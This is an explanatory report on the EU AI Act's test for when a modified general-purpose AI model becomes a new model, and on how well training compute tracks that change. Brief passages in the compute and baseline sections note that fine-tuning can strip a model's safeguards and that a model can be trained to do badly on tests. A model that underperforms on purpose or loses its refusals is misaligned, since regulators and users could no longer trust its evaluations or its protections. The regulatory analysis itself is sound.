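# Judging whether a modified general-purpose AI model has changed significantly without measuring training compute

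## The legal test for a significant change and its compute criterion

Chapter V of the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, coding assistants and many other products. Many companies take a model that another company has released, train it further on their own material and sell the result. For example, a software firm might fine-tune a released language model on contracts and court decisions and offer it to law offices under its own brand. The firm has to know whether it has only customised another company's model or has legally become the provider of a new one. A provider must give the authorities technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and it has considerably more duties if its model is among the most capable.

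Misjudging whether a change is significant can be expensive. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, evaluate their models, and restrict the models' access to the market, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On 24 August, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

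### The basic terms

Under Article 3(63) of the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that has significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. Its provider is the person or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, for money or free of charge. A downstream modifier is anyone who changes the model, other than the original provider or someone acting for it. The model before the change is the original model, and the model after it is the modified model.

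A general-purpose AI model consists mainly of weights (also called parameters), the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this adjustment takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule that testers use to compare models. Developers can change a finished model in many ways, seven of which come up repeatedly.

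- Fine-tuning: the developer trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.
- Reinforcement learning: the developer scores the model's own outputs and trains it to produce more of the kind that score well.
- Distillation: the developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a larger one.
- Quantisation: the developer stores the weights with fewer digits, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.
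- Pruning: the developer deletes weights, or whole blocks of them, that seem to contribute little.
- Unlearning: the developer alters the model so that it loses a particular body of knowledge or a particular skill.
- Merging: the developer combines the weights of two or more models into one.

Some of these need hardly any training.

### The test in section 3.2 of the guidelines

According to recital 97 of the Act (part of the explanatory text before the articles), general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". The legislators did not say what kind of modification creates a new model or who must then comply, as the law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The European Commission tried to address this on 18 July 2025, in section 3.2 of its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

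The Commission takes the position that most modifications should not change who is responsible. A downstream modifier becomes a provider only when its modification causes a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. (A "substantial modification" is a different legal test, which concerns high-risk AI systems.) The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modifier counts as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

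The annex to the European Commission's guidelines gives a common approximation for large language models, C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). One of its worked examples is a model with 1.54 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The criterion is a third of the original training compute, here about 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP. If a modifier retrains all the weights, P stays the same and cancels out, so the criterion becomes a third of the original number of tokens, or 6 trillion in this example. If the firm with the contracts had trained this model on a billion tokens of legal text, it would have used about 9 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 1/6,000 of the compute needed to meet the criterion.

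The Commission accepts an estimate that, in the provider's best judgement, is accurate to within 30%. If that margin applies to both the numerator and the denominator, a modification estimated at exactly one third could actually be anywhere between about 18% and 62%.

The modifier often does not know how much compute was used to train the original model, because its provider has not disclosed the figure. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead. The threshold depends on whether the original model carries systemic risk, which the Act defines as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. This risk comes from "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities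 once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. For an original model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of that amount, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For any other model, it is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of the 10^23 FLOP above which the Commission generally considers a language model to be general-purpose.

These replacements can be much stricter than the rule they replace. By the formula, a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the threshold for presuming systemic risk. A modifier who knows this figure meets the criterion after training on 5 trillion further tokens. One who cannot find it out meets the criterion after about 80 billion, roughly a sixtieth as many. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's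 Legal Edge, identifies the unknown original compute as a difficulty in applying the criterion, along with the vagueness of the phrase "significant change".

### Why a third, and why a third of the original

The European Commission justifies the threshold on the grounds that a model modified with this much compute is expected to have changed enough that someone should be responsible for the change. Regulators and companies that build on the model may need to know about its new properties, so the modifier has documentation duties. Such a large modification will probably also have used a lot of data, which is why the duties include a copyright policy and a public training summary. Where the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission argues that its provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a modification would change the risk, so the modifier must assess it. The Commission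 offers no experiment or measurement to support one third rather than a tenth or a half. It concedes that few modifications may meet the criterion now, but the rule is meant for a future in which modifiers use more compute.

The Commission says it made the threshold relative to treat models equally whatever their size. The compute needed for a given modification grows with the size of the model, because each additional token passes through all the parameters. In April 2025 the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* consulted on a fixed threshold of roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP for ordinary general-purpose models. A modifier of a one-billion-parameter model would have reached it after 500 billion tokens, and a modifier of a 70-billion-parameter model after about 7 billion. Under the final rule the number of parameters no longer matters in this way. Orrick's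 comparison of the two texts, *EU Commission* (2025), describes the threshold as unchanged, but the draft set it at a third of a fixed legal threshold, while the final text sets it at a third of the compute used to train the original model.

Although the relative threshold treats models of different sizes equally, it treats models trained on different amounts of data unequally. Two models in the Commission's annex illustrate this. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, and the other has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. If a modifier trains each on 2 trillion more tokens, the first modification uses about 61% of the original compute and the second under 6%. The modifier becomes a provider in the first case but not in the second, yet the relative threshold alone does not show which model changed more.

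### What follows from a yes

For a model without systemic risk, the consequences are fairly light. Recital 109 limits a modifier's duties to the modification, and the European Commission explains this in section 3.2.1. The technical documentation needs to cover only the modification, and the copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data the modifier used. A modifier established outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. If the law-office firm were the model's provider, it could therefore add its own pages to the original documentation instead of reconstructing how another company trained the model. If it is not the model's provider, it may still be the provider of an AI system, the finished product with its interface, and have to meet the Act's requirements for that product.

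If the original model carried systemic risk, a downstream modifier who becomes the provider of the modified model also takes on the systemic-risk duties under section 3.2.2, because the Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too. The new provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the requirement or of learning that it will meet it. It must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The AI Office stated in its draft that these duties would not be limited to the modification and that the modifier would have to assess systemic risk anew. The final text omits that statement, but the limits in section 3.2.1 concern documentation, copyright and the training summary, so the natural reading is that the systemic-risk duties apply in full.

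The final text is also wider than the April draft, in which the AI Office proposed imposing the systemic-risk duties only for a significant change in systemic risk. A significant change in any of the three properties is now enough. For example, greatly broadening a systemic-risk model's range of languages without changing its dangerous capabilities could make the modifier subject to the full set of duties, though the modifier has the right to contest the classification.

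The final guidelines are narrower in another respect, because Section 3.2 omits a second route to the systemic-risk duties that the AI Office had proposed. Under that route, a modifier of a model below 10^25 FLOP would have added its own compute to the original model's and become a systemic-risk provider if the sum passed 10^25. For example, a modifier that used 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP on an original model of 9 × 10^24 would have qualified, since the sum is 1.05 × 10^25. That modification is only 17% of the original compute, which is too little to meet the compute criterion in the final guidelines. The modifier could still become the provider of a new model, but only under the underlying test of whether the model has changed significantly.

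### Who made the change

The original provider never has to judge whether a change to its own model is significant. In section 2.2 of the guidelines, the European Commission starts a model's lifecycle at the large pre-training run, the main round of training that gives the model its general abilities. Whatever the provider then does to the model, or has others do on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle, before or after release. The Commission takes this approach because providers develop models through overlapping steps, including distillation, quantisation and merging, which make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

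The AI Office's April consultation draft had taken another view. Under section 3.1.2, a company's changes to its own model could also produce a "distinct model" if they used more than a third of the relevant compute threshold (about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for the general duties and about 3 × 10^24 for the systemic-risk duties). The Commission dropped this after the consultation. As a result, the same change to the same weights can create a new provider if an outsider makes it, but not if the original provider does. The original provider already has to keep its documentation up to date and, for a systemic-risk model, continue assessing the risk, so the test serves to decide whether somebody else must take on duties for the change.

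Sometimes it is unclear who the modifier is. Many companies never hold the weights of the model they fine-tune. They work through an API, an interface for sending training examples to the original provider's servers. In a footnote to section 3.2, the Commission says that control over the weights may be an important factor in such cases, which it leaves to case-by-case assessment. Later answers from the AI Office also tie the duties to the level of modification and to operational control over the result, according to CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The law-office firm might therefore not be a downstream modifier if it worked through an API.

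Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this grace period to the model's whole life. Whether a modification made after August 2025 could jeopardise it depends on what counts as a new model. The law firm Clifford Chance, in *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), found that the Commission had only partly answered that question.

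### Whether the text has changed since 2025

Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update of 30 July, dates the Commission's guidelines to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another, but it describes the criteria of the 2025 text. The Commission's publication page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still gave 18 July 2025 as the only date on 1 May 2026, after the supposed April edition. That page cannot rule out a revision in July 2026, but 18 July 2026 looks much more like a mistake in the year than a new edition, because the day and month are the same. In June 2026 the law firm CMS was still advising on the one-third criterion in *General-purpose AI models*, which calls the figure an indicative rule of thumb and the significant change itself the core test.

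### The room for other evidence

CMS has the order right, because section 3.2 makes the significant change the condition and the compute figure an indicator of it. This matters for anyone who wants to judge a change directly. The European Commission does not always keep the two apart. In its *General FAQ*, it says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it equates with using more than a third of the original compute, and it omits the word "indicative". Read alone, that passage would suggest that only compute counts, but the FAQ is a summary of the guidelines, and the Commission repeats on the same page that a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary.

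The guidelines also leave room for criteria other than training compute, mostly in section 2.1, which covers whether a model is general-purpose at all. There the European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and says it will keep looking for other criteria that smaller companies could apply relatively easily. In a footnote, it says it may consider benchmarks in the future. In April, the AI Office had already called benchmarks and similar tools "too immature" to form the basis of reliable criteria.

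Section 2.1 also has an express exception. A model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP is not a general-purpose model if, exceptionally, it does not show significant generality, and a model trained with less is one if it does show significant generality. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech, which meets the compute criterion but falls outside the definition. Section 3.2 has no such exception, and the Commission does not say anywhere what happens when a modifier uses more than a third of the original model's training compute but the model hardly changes, or uses far less but the model changes a great deal.

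The Commission may have left the exception out on purpose, to give modifiers a firmer rule so that companies know in advance where they stand. Or the exception may be implied, since the Commission uses the same words, "indicative criterion", in both sections and makes a significant change the condition in section 3.2. The second reading fits the wording better, and it also fits the Commission's general statement in section 1 that each case needs its own assessment. But nobody can rely on an implied exception with confidence until the Commission says what evidence it would accept, from whom, and how large a change has to be.

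The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The one-third figure does not appear in the Act, so a court could accept it, adjust it or assess the change to the model directly. Until a case reaches the Court, the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, and a modifier that wants to depart from the compute figure, in either direction, will need evidence about the model itself.

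## How well training compute tracks the change in a model

The European Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall short of the one-third criterion. All the documented modifications below used less than a third of the original model's training compute, and most used less than a tenth, but some still changed the model a great deal.

The model's original developer made some of these changes. They stand in for third-party changes, since the compute and the effect on the weights would be the same whoever made them.

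### Large changes from little compute

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length in writing before it answers. DeepSeek built it from its own base model, V3, largely through reinforcement learning. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites an outside estimate that this later training used about 20% of DeepSeek's compute. That is about a quarter of the compute used in pre-training, so a third party doing the same would not have met the criterion. Erben, Negele and colleagues describe the improvement as disproportionately large for the compute, but they warn that one model may not be representative.

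DeepSeek's figures suggest that the share was much smaller. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, DeepSeek ran 512 H800 processors for about 198 hours to train a first version, R1-Zero, and about 80 hours to train R1 itself. It used another 5,000 processor-hours to make training data, for a total of roughly 147,000. For that to be a fifth of all the compute, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 in about twelve days on the 2,048 H800s that Erben and colleagues mention. They put the usual training time of a leading model at two to four months, which would make the share between 2.5% and 5%. Processor-hours are only a rough guide to FLOP, because reinforcement learning and pre-training may keep the processors busy to different degrees. Even so, the 5% estimate would have to be more than six times too low for R1 to reach a third.

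Smaller models gave similar results earlier. In 2023 Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on synthetic data (text written by another model) and raised its score on GSM8K, a standard benchmark of mathematical reasoning, from 45% to 68%. Erben and colleagues report that this took about 2% of the original training compute. Even a model with 125 million parameters reached 63% with similar methods. Developers had previously needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80%. These gains show a large change in one ability, but they are little evidence of a change in generality because they come from a single benchmark. Erben and colleagues add that small models seem to lack the flexibility of larger ones across subjects, and they cite research that places the threshold for broader improvements in reasoning at about 1.6 billion parameters.

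Tülu 405B is a true third-party case, because the research institute AllenAI built it on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In one stage, AllenAI collected pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt and trained the model to favour the better one. Erben and colleagues estimate that this stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the 4 × 10^25 FLOP used for the original model. They give an average evaluation score of 58.2 without this stage and 61.2 with it. This gain is modest, so the low compute figure correctly indicates a small change in average score. But they warn that such techniques can considerably strengthen particular capabilities that matter for systemic risk, and an average can hide this.

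This was already known when the Commission wrote its guidelines. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) compare three older families of fine-tuned models with their base models. Bloomz and Flan had been trained to follow instructions, and Google had trained Minerva on mathematics. The fine-tuning used less than 10% of the training compute in every case, but they conclude that it can have a significant effect, particularly on narrow tasks. They also quote a 2023 report by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, according to which a method called UL2R drastically improved performance on practical tasks using 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. Citing a 2023 paper by Tom Davidson and colleagues, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, they write that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the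 pre-training compute and sometimes less than 0.01%.

Defenders of the criterion can reply that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities a model already has. Pistillo and Villalobos call this the generally accepted view and cite two studies of models' inner workings in support. In one, Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning rarely alters the underlying capabilities and typically adds only a minimal transformation on top of them. That study is weak evidence about the large reinforcement-learning runs behind models like R1, because it used artificial, tightly controlled tasks and dates from 2023, before those runs.

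But if V3 could already reason in some latent form and DeepSeek merely brought this out, whether its capabilities changed depends on what "capability" means. It could mean whatever a skilled tester can get out of the model with enough effort, or what an ordinary user gets. The Commission has not said which it means. The second definition is the one that matters to a company that builds products on the model, and under that definition R1 was a significant change.

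### Small changes from much compute

The evidence for the opposite error comes mainly from scaling laws, formulas that relate compute to performance and are fitted to many training runs. Performance here usually means test loss, a model's error in predicting text it has not seen.

Pistillo and Villalobos use one of these formulas, the Chinchilla scaling law, to work out how much further training it takes to improve a model detectably. In their version, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. They put the standard deviation of the loss at about 1%, so they require a 2% fall to be 95% certain that the model has improved. Since 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144, this takes 14.4% more compute. They round this up to 15% and propose that fine-tuning that uses more than this should count towards the compute threshold in Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US order that has since lapsed.

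By the same formula, a third more compute, which is the Commission's criterion, multiplies the loss by 1.333^(−0.15) ≈ 0.958. This is a fall of about 4%, roughly twice the smallest change that Pistillo and Villalobos consider detectable. The real effect of a modification is probably smaller, because the formula assumes that developers enlarge the model and its training data together, while a modifier usually keeps the model's size and can only add data. So a company that continued the original training on more text of the same kind could meet the criterion and end up with a model that is measurably but only slightly better. If it spent the same compute on text in a language the model barely knew, or on reinforcement learning, the change could be far greater.

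Merging can also add compute without a matching change in the model. Erben and colleagues note that when a developer combines two independently trained models, their compute may be added together, but their capabilities do not grow in proportion.

### What counts as training compute

How much compute a modification used depends on how training compute is defined. The European Commission gives two definitions in the annex to its guidelines. For a model without systemic risk, training compute is the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For a model with systemic risk, it is the cumulative compute, which as a general rule includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, even data the developer discards.

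The Commission leaves a good deal out of the cumulative figure:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to provoke harmful behaviour), because they only diagnose the model;
- experiments that improve the model only through what the developers learn from them;
- training the parent model in distillation;
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning;
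- repeating calculations to save memory.

Whether a modifier becomes a provider can depend on how the compute used to generate synthetic data is counted. The Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the original model writes the samples and all are equally long, generation takes 200 units of compute and training takes 60. Only the 60 count for an ordinary model, but all 260 count for a systemic-risk model, although the weights change in exactly the same way. If the developer keeps only the best sample out of 100, 6 units count for an ordinary model and 206 for a systemic-risk model. A modifier of a systemic-risk model that used 1% of the original compute to update the parameters would then reach 34% and become a provider. If it published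 the samples, its total would fall back to 1% because generating them would no longer count.

Reinforcement learning raises the same problem, because the model has to generate answers before it can learn from them. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme example. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and only about 10^11 FLOP to learn from it. It was not a general-purpose model, but they see similar self-play methods emerging in language models.

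They also disagree with the Commission about which generated data should count. Under their proposal, generated data counts only if it depends on the current state of the model in training and would be of little use for training another model. Reusable synthetic data would not count, even if the developer kept it private. They acknowledge that recital 111 of the Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to include. Both positions are reasonable, but they can lead to different conclusions about the same modification.

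Distillation lets a modifier benefit from compute it does not have to count. A company could train the original model on the answers of a much stronger one, and the Commission excludes the compute used to train that stronger model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing a model in this way can reduce the compute needed by up to a factor of ten, so a modification using 4% of the original compute might have the same effect as one using 40%. They concede that the experiments behind such estimates were not designed to measure savings, so tenfold is a rough upper figure.

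Counting the compute used to train the stronger model would not solve this, because nobody can say how much of it contributed to the student model's abilities. UltraFeedback, a data set for training models on human-like preferences, contains answers from 17 models, and many of their developers have never disclosed their training compute. Erben and colleagues conclude that there is no reliable way to convert a gain from outside sources into an amount of compute.

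For merged models, the European Commission includes the compute used to train the combined weights in the finished model's cumulative total, but it does not say whether that compute also counts towards the modification. Suppose a company merges the original model with another that took just as much compute to train. The merging itself takes almost none, so the modification used either nearly 0% or 100% of the original compute, depending on whether the other model's training compute counts. As a partial solution for models that share a base, Erben and colleagues suggest counting the base once and adding the compute each developer used to specialise its own version. Where a developer uses several existing models as components of a larger one, they would count only the component that took the most compute to train. They admit that a developer could then hide compute by combining one large model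 with many slightly smaller ones.

### How accurate the estimates are

After deciding which compute to count, the modifier has to estimate it. Besides the formula based on parameters and tokens, the European Commission describes one based on hardware, C = N × L × H × U. Here N is the number of processors, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the share of that speed they achieved. Providers may use any method that stays within the 30% margin, but they have to document their assumptions and the uncertainty.

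For 23 models with enough published information, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods of estimating training compute differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They recommend requiring both estimates and taking the geometric mean, which would reduce the typical deviation to about 18%. The Commission did not adopt this recommendation. A modifier who estimates its own compute by one method and uses an original provider's figure from the other could therefore calculate a share of 24% or 47% when the modification actually used exactly a third of the original model's compute.

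Such errors hardly matter for the threshold Erben and colleagues were writing about, which is 10^25 FLOP for systemic risk. They point out that thresholds of this kind separate models by orders of magnitude, so reporting 4 × 10^25 instead of 2 × 10^25 changes little. They would even let providers leave out techniques that together use less than 20% of the total compute, because this is close to the measurement error. By DeepSeek's own figures, applying that allowance to modifications would let a provider leave out all of R1's reasoning training. A criterion of one third needs much finer measurement than the thresholds from which the Commission took the method.

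### The case for compute

Compute still has practical advantages over testing the model. A modifier can calculate it from the size of the model and the amount of data it plans to use, so it knows before it starts whether it will become a provider. The calculation gives a single number, and a small company can do it without a testing team. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds* (an earlier paper with the same main title as the Joint Research Centre's study), consider compute the most suitable metric currently available for deciding which models deserve regulatory scrutiny. They note that compute correlates with capabilities and risks, and stress that developers can measure it early and outsiders can verify it.

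Erben, Heim and colleagues develop this argument for the EU. They show that loss falls as training compute rises across 231 language models. They also argue that a measure based on compute is hard to evade, since a developer who uses less compute generally gets a weaker model, and that the cost of compute directs regulation towards the companies with the most resources. A regulator can check a declared figure without seeing the model or its data, by comparing the two methods of estimation or by asking the cloud company that rented out the processors.

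Benchmarks have weaknesses that matter to anyone using them to measure a change in a model. Scores depend on how testers word the prompts. A developer can train a model to do badly on a test, and the model that a regulator evaluates may not be the one on sale. A model may also be able to do something that testers failed to get it to do. A rule based on compute avoids arguments over which tests to use, and a company cannot change the result by choosing favourable tests.

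Some in industry accept compute for similar reasons. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, supports it "for now" as an imperfect indicator, partly because providers already have to track it for other duties under the Act. The paper also asks for a capabilities-based alternative, but concedes that benchmarks do not yet offer enough legal certainty to be relied on fully. By contrast, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), from the developer Cohere, points to growing evidence that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk.

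### Which errors this answers

Most of the defence of training compute concerns new models. Erben and colleagues recommend compute for finding the 10 to 20 most advanced models in the world, which is a different task from deciding whether one model has changed. For training after the pre-training stage, they find that compute correlates only weakly with performance averaged over many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on individual ones. They also warn that compute thresholds would stop working as a preventive tool if companies improved finished base models with techniques that use little compute. Many downstream modifiers do roughly this.

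Knowing the compute before training starts is also less of an advantage for a modification. A developer has nothing to test before training a new model, but a modifier already has the original model and can run the same tests before and after changing it. If the modification takes days, as R1's training did, rather than months, waiting for the result causes little delay. A company deciding whether to start would still want to know its legal position first, and it can work that out from a compute estimate.

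When compute is hard to attribute, a fixed counting rule can help even if it is somewhat arbitrary. If the Commission stated how to count merged models under section 3.2, two companies could at least reach the same figure. That figure might not reflect how much the model changed, and Erben and colleagues expect each new definition to encourage techniques that comply with its wording but avoid its purpose.

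The defence is stronger for modifications that use much compute but change the model little, because few companies can afford them and the duties for ordinary models are light. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 15% of the compute for a model at 10^26 FLOP would cost over 15 million dollars, so only large organisations would reach their threshold. But small companies can afford a third of a small model's compute. Erben and colleagues put the price of 10^25 FLOP at about 7 million dollars. At that rate, a company modifying the 1.54-billion-parameter model in the Commission's annex would meet the criterion after spending roughly 40,000 dollars, and the price of compute has been falling.

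The defence is weakest for large changes made with little compute. Lowering the threshold would not solve this. On DeepSeek's figures, R1 would also fall below a 15% threshold, as would the mathematics model that improved with 2%, and a threshold low enough to include them would also include a great deal of routine fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos propose adjusting the compute count when a developer uses a technique that saves compute, for example by assuming a saving of up to tenfold for distillation or 20% to 76% for expanding an existing model. This could bring the figures closer to the real change. But each adjustment is itself an estimate of how much a technique improves a model, so the regulator would again need the kind of measurement that compute was supposed to make unnecessary.

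Erben and colleagues also respond to the objection that small amounts of compute can produce capable models by pointing out that the Commission can designate a model as carrying systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact, regardless of the compute used. This is a real safeguard against the most dangerous cases. But designation places duties on the model's provider, and it does not settle whether a downstream modifier has become that provider. If a company made an ordinary model dangerous using 2% of the model's original training compute, the Commission would still have to show that the change was significant before it could hold the company responsible under section 3.2, and the compute figure would be evidence against that.

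## Recording what was modified and what it predicts

To show how much a model has changed, a modifier first has to establish which two models to compare and what it did to turn one into the other. If it gets this wrong, even careful tests will measure the wrong difference. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose comparing how the two models behave. They also look for quantities that a modifier can record during the modification and use to predict the change without fully testing the model.

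### Which original model

A provider often releases a base version of a model, a version trained to follow instructions and several later updates. These are legally one model, as Orrick notes, but they can behave very differently. Suppose a company trains the base version to hold conversations. The resulting model will differ greatly from the base version, but perhaps hardly at all from the conversational version the original provider already sells.

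The better baseline is the version the modifier started from, because the difference then reflects only the modifier's work. Comparing the modified model with the provider's own conversational version is also useful because it shows whether the modifier has put anything new on the market. If the modifier downloaded the weights, it can identify the version by a checksum, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if the file changes. If it works through an API, it should note the dated version name and run its baseline tests before the provider updates or withdraws that version.

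The modifier also has to record the safeguards, which can include training in the weights that makes the model refuse certain requests and separate filters that screen prompts and answers. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, point out that providers often sell a model together with such filters and call the whole package a model. Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, also covers product-level safety filtering. If a modifier tests the original model through a filtered service and its own version without a filter, any rise in harmful answers may come from the missing filter rather than the training. The modifier should therefore test both models without filters, and then both as users would get them.

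Refusals need their own baseline measurement because they are easily lost when a model is modified. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) repeatedly gives the example of a small amount of fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards.

### Chains of modifications

Many models go through several rounds of modification. If a company compares each version only with the previous one, the model can change substantially overall without any single step looking significant. A company that makes all the changes itself should therefore compare the latest version with the one it first obtained.

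Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend measuring the distance between two models by adding up the differences between their levels in several broad abilities (the next section explains how to obtain the levels). When several companies modify a model in turn, each starts from a different version, but the distances between successive versions add up exactly to the distance between the first model and the last if the modifications affect different abilities or move the same ability in the same direction. Suppose three companies in turn each raise a model's reasoning by 0.4 of a level, and the threshold for a significant change is 1.0 (an invented figure). No single company's change reaches the threshold, but the last model is 1.2 levels from the first.

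If one step reverses another, the sum overstates the total change, but it can never understate it. So if every company passes on its own figure, someone has to test the last model against the first only when the sum is above the threshold.

Measuring the distance cannot determine which of the three companies should become the provider. The last one puts the final model on the market and can best test it, but it caused only a third of the change. Recital 109 limits a modifier's duties to its own modification, which is a reason to judge each company only by the change it made. However, nobody may then be responsible for the accumulated change.

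At the least, each company needs to know what the previous ones did. Williams and colleagues suggest that regulators could require downstream developers to keep records of the original model and their changes to it. They borrow the idea from EU food law, which requires a business to know who supplied a product and who it passed the product on to.

A model that keeps learning from its users after release changes continuously, so there are no natural points at which to compare versions. The company running it could save a copy at fixed intervals and compare each copy with the first. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count a chatbot that merely remembers a user's preferences as this kind of model, because only the model's input changes. They also doubt that providers could get changes from continued learning approved in advance, as the Act allows for high-risk systems. They know of no technique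 that limits in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change behaviour, and they do not expect one soon.

### Merged models

A merged model has two parents, and either could serve as the original model. Suppose one parent has level 4 in reasoning and level 2 in languages, and the other has the reverse. A merged model with level 4 in both abilities is two levels away from each parent in total, and so is one with level 3 in both, even though only the first combines the parents' strengths and the second is a compromise between them. A modifier should therefore compare the merged model with both parents and report each ability separately as well as the total.

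If a single comparison has to decide whether a merged model has changed significantly, it seems fairer to compare the model with the parent it most resembles. When the two behave almost identically, that parent's provider has already documented most of what the merged model can do. But this comparison could miss a change in safeguards. If the parent refuses dangerous requests and the merged model does not, the modifier has to report that separately, however small the difference in abilities.

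A company can combine two models without merging them by leaving both intact and adding a program that sends each question to one or the other. Sun and colleagues treat trained parts as a single model if they produce a result together but cannot produce one separately. By that rule, the company has built a system that contains two unmodified models.

### What counts as a change to the model

Not everything a company does with a model modifies it. Pacchiardi and colleagues sort the common alterations into three groups.

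- Alterations that cannot substantially change behaviour: storing the model in another file format, running it on other chips, or doing the same calculations by a more efficient method.
- Techniques that work on the system around the model: better prompts, tools, software that organises the model's work into steps (scaffolding), and other ways of choosing among its possible outputs.
- Alterations that do change the model: fine-tuning (in which they include reinforcement learning and distillation), unlearning, pruning and quantisation.

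They place an alteration in the first group only if the model's results stay the same, and a company should check this instead of assuming it. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. Storing the weights in a new format is harmless if every number stays the same, but storing them with fewer digits quantises the model. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that the model should interact with people and its surroundings at a similar pace. A model that gives the same answers a hundred times faster could be useful for different purposes.

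The boundary between the other two groups matters more, because a company whose changes fall on the system side has not modified the model, whatever its product can do.

### An agent built on unchanged weights

Suppose the firm that serves law offices does not change the original model's weights. Instead, it gives the model a searchable database of court decisions, a program for editing documents, a memory of earlier steps and an instruction to keep working until a contract is finished. The result is an agent that can complete whole tasks the original model could not do in a chat window.

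The firm has changed the system and not the model, according to Pacchiardi and colleagues' classification. Sun and colleagues reach the same result with a test they derive from the OECD's description of an AI model. Under this test, something belongs to the model if it is both a component of the AI system and made up of trained parameters. They also include the architecture, the exact plan of calculations that uses those parameters, because the parameters can do nothing without it. Prompts, the settings that control randomness and the database of court decisions all fail the test. Sun and colleagues classify agents as systems because an agent combines one or more models with memory, tools and a connection to its surroundings.

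Williams and colleagues define a downstream developer more broadly, as anyone who modifies another actor's model through fine-tuning, scaffolding or other techniques, which would include the firm with the agent. This makes sense for a study of risk, because an agent's abilities can cause harm whether they come from the weights or from the software around them. But the AI Act has separate rules for models and systems, and CMS notes that the two can have different providers. The narrower definition of a model therefore fits the Act better.

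A criminal case in China shows that a court can hold a system's developers responsible without finding that they changed the underlying model. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app that ran on another company's model, of producing obscene material for profit. According to Sun and colleagues, the developers argued that the model could already produce such text. The court looked at what they had added, including changes to the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and how they had set up the safety constraints.

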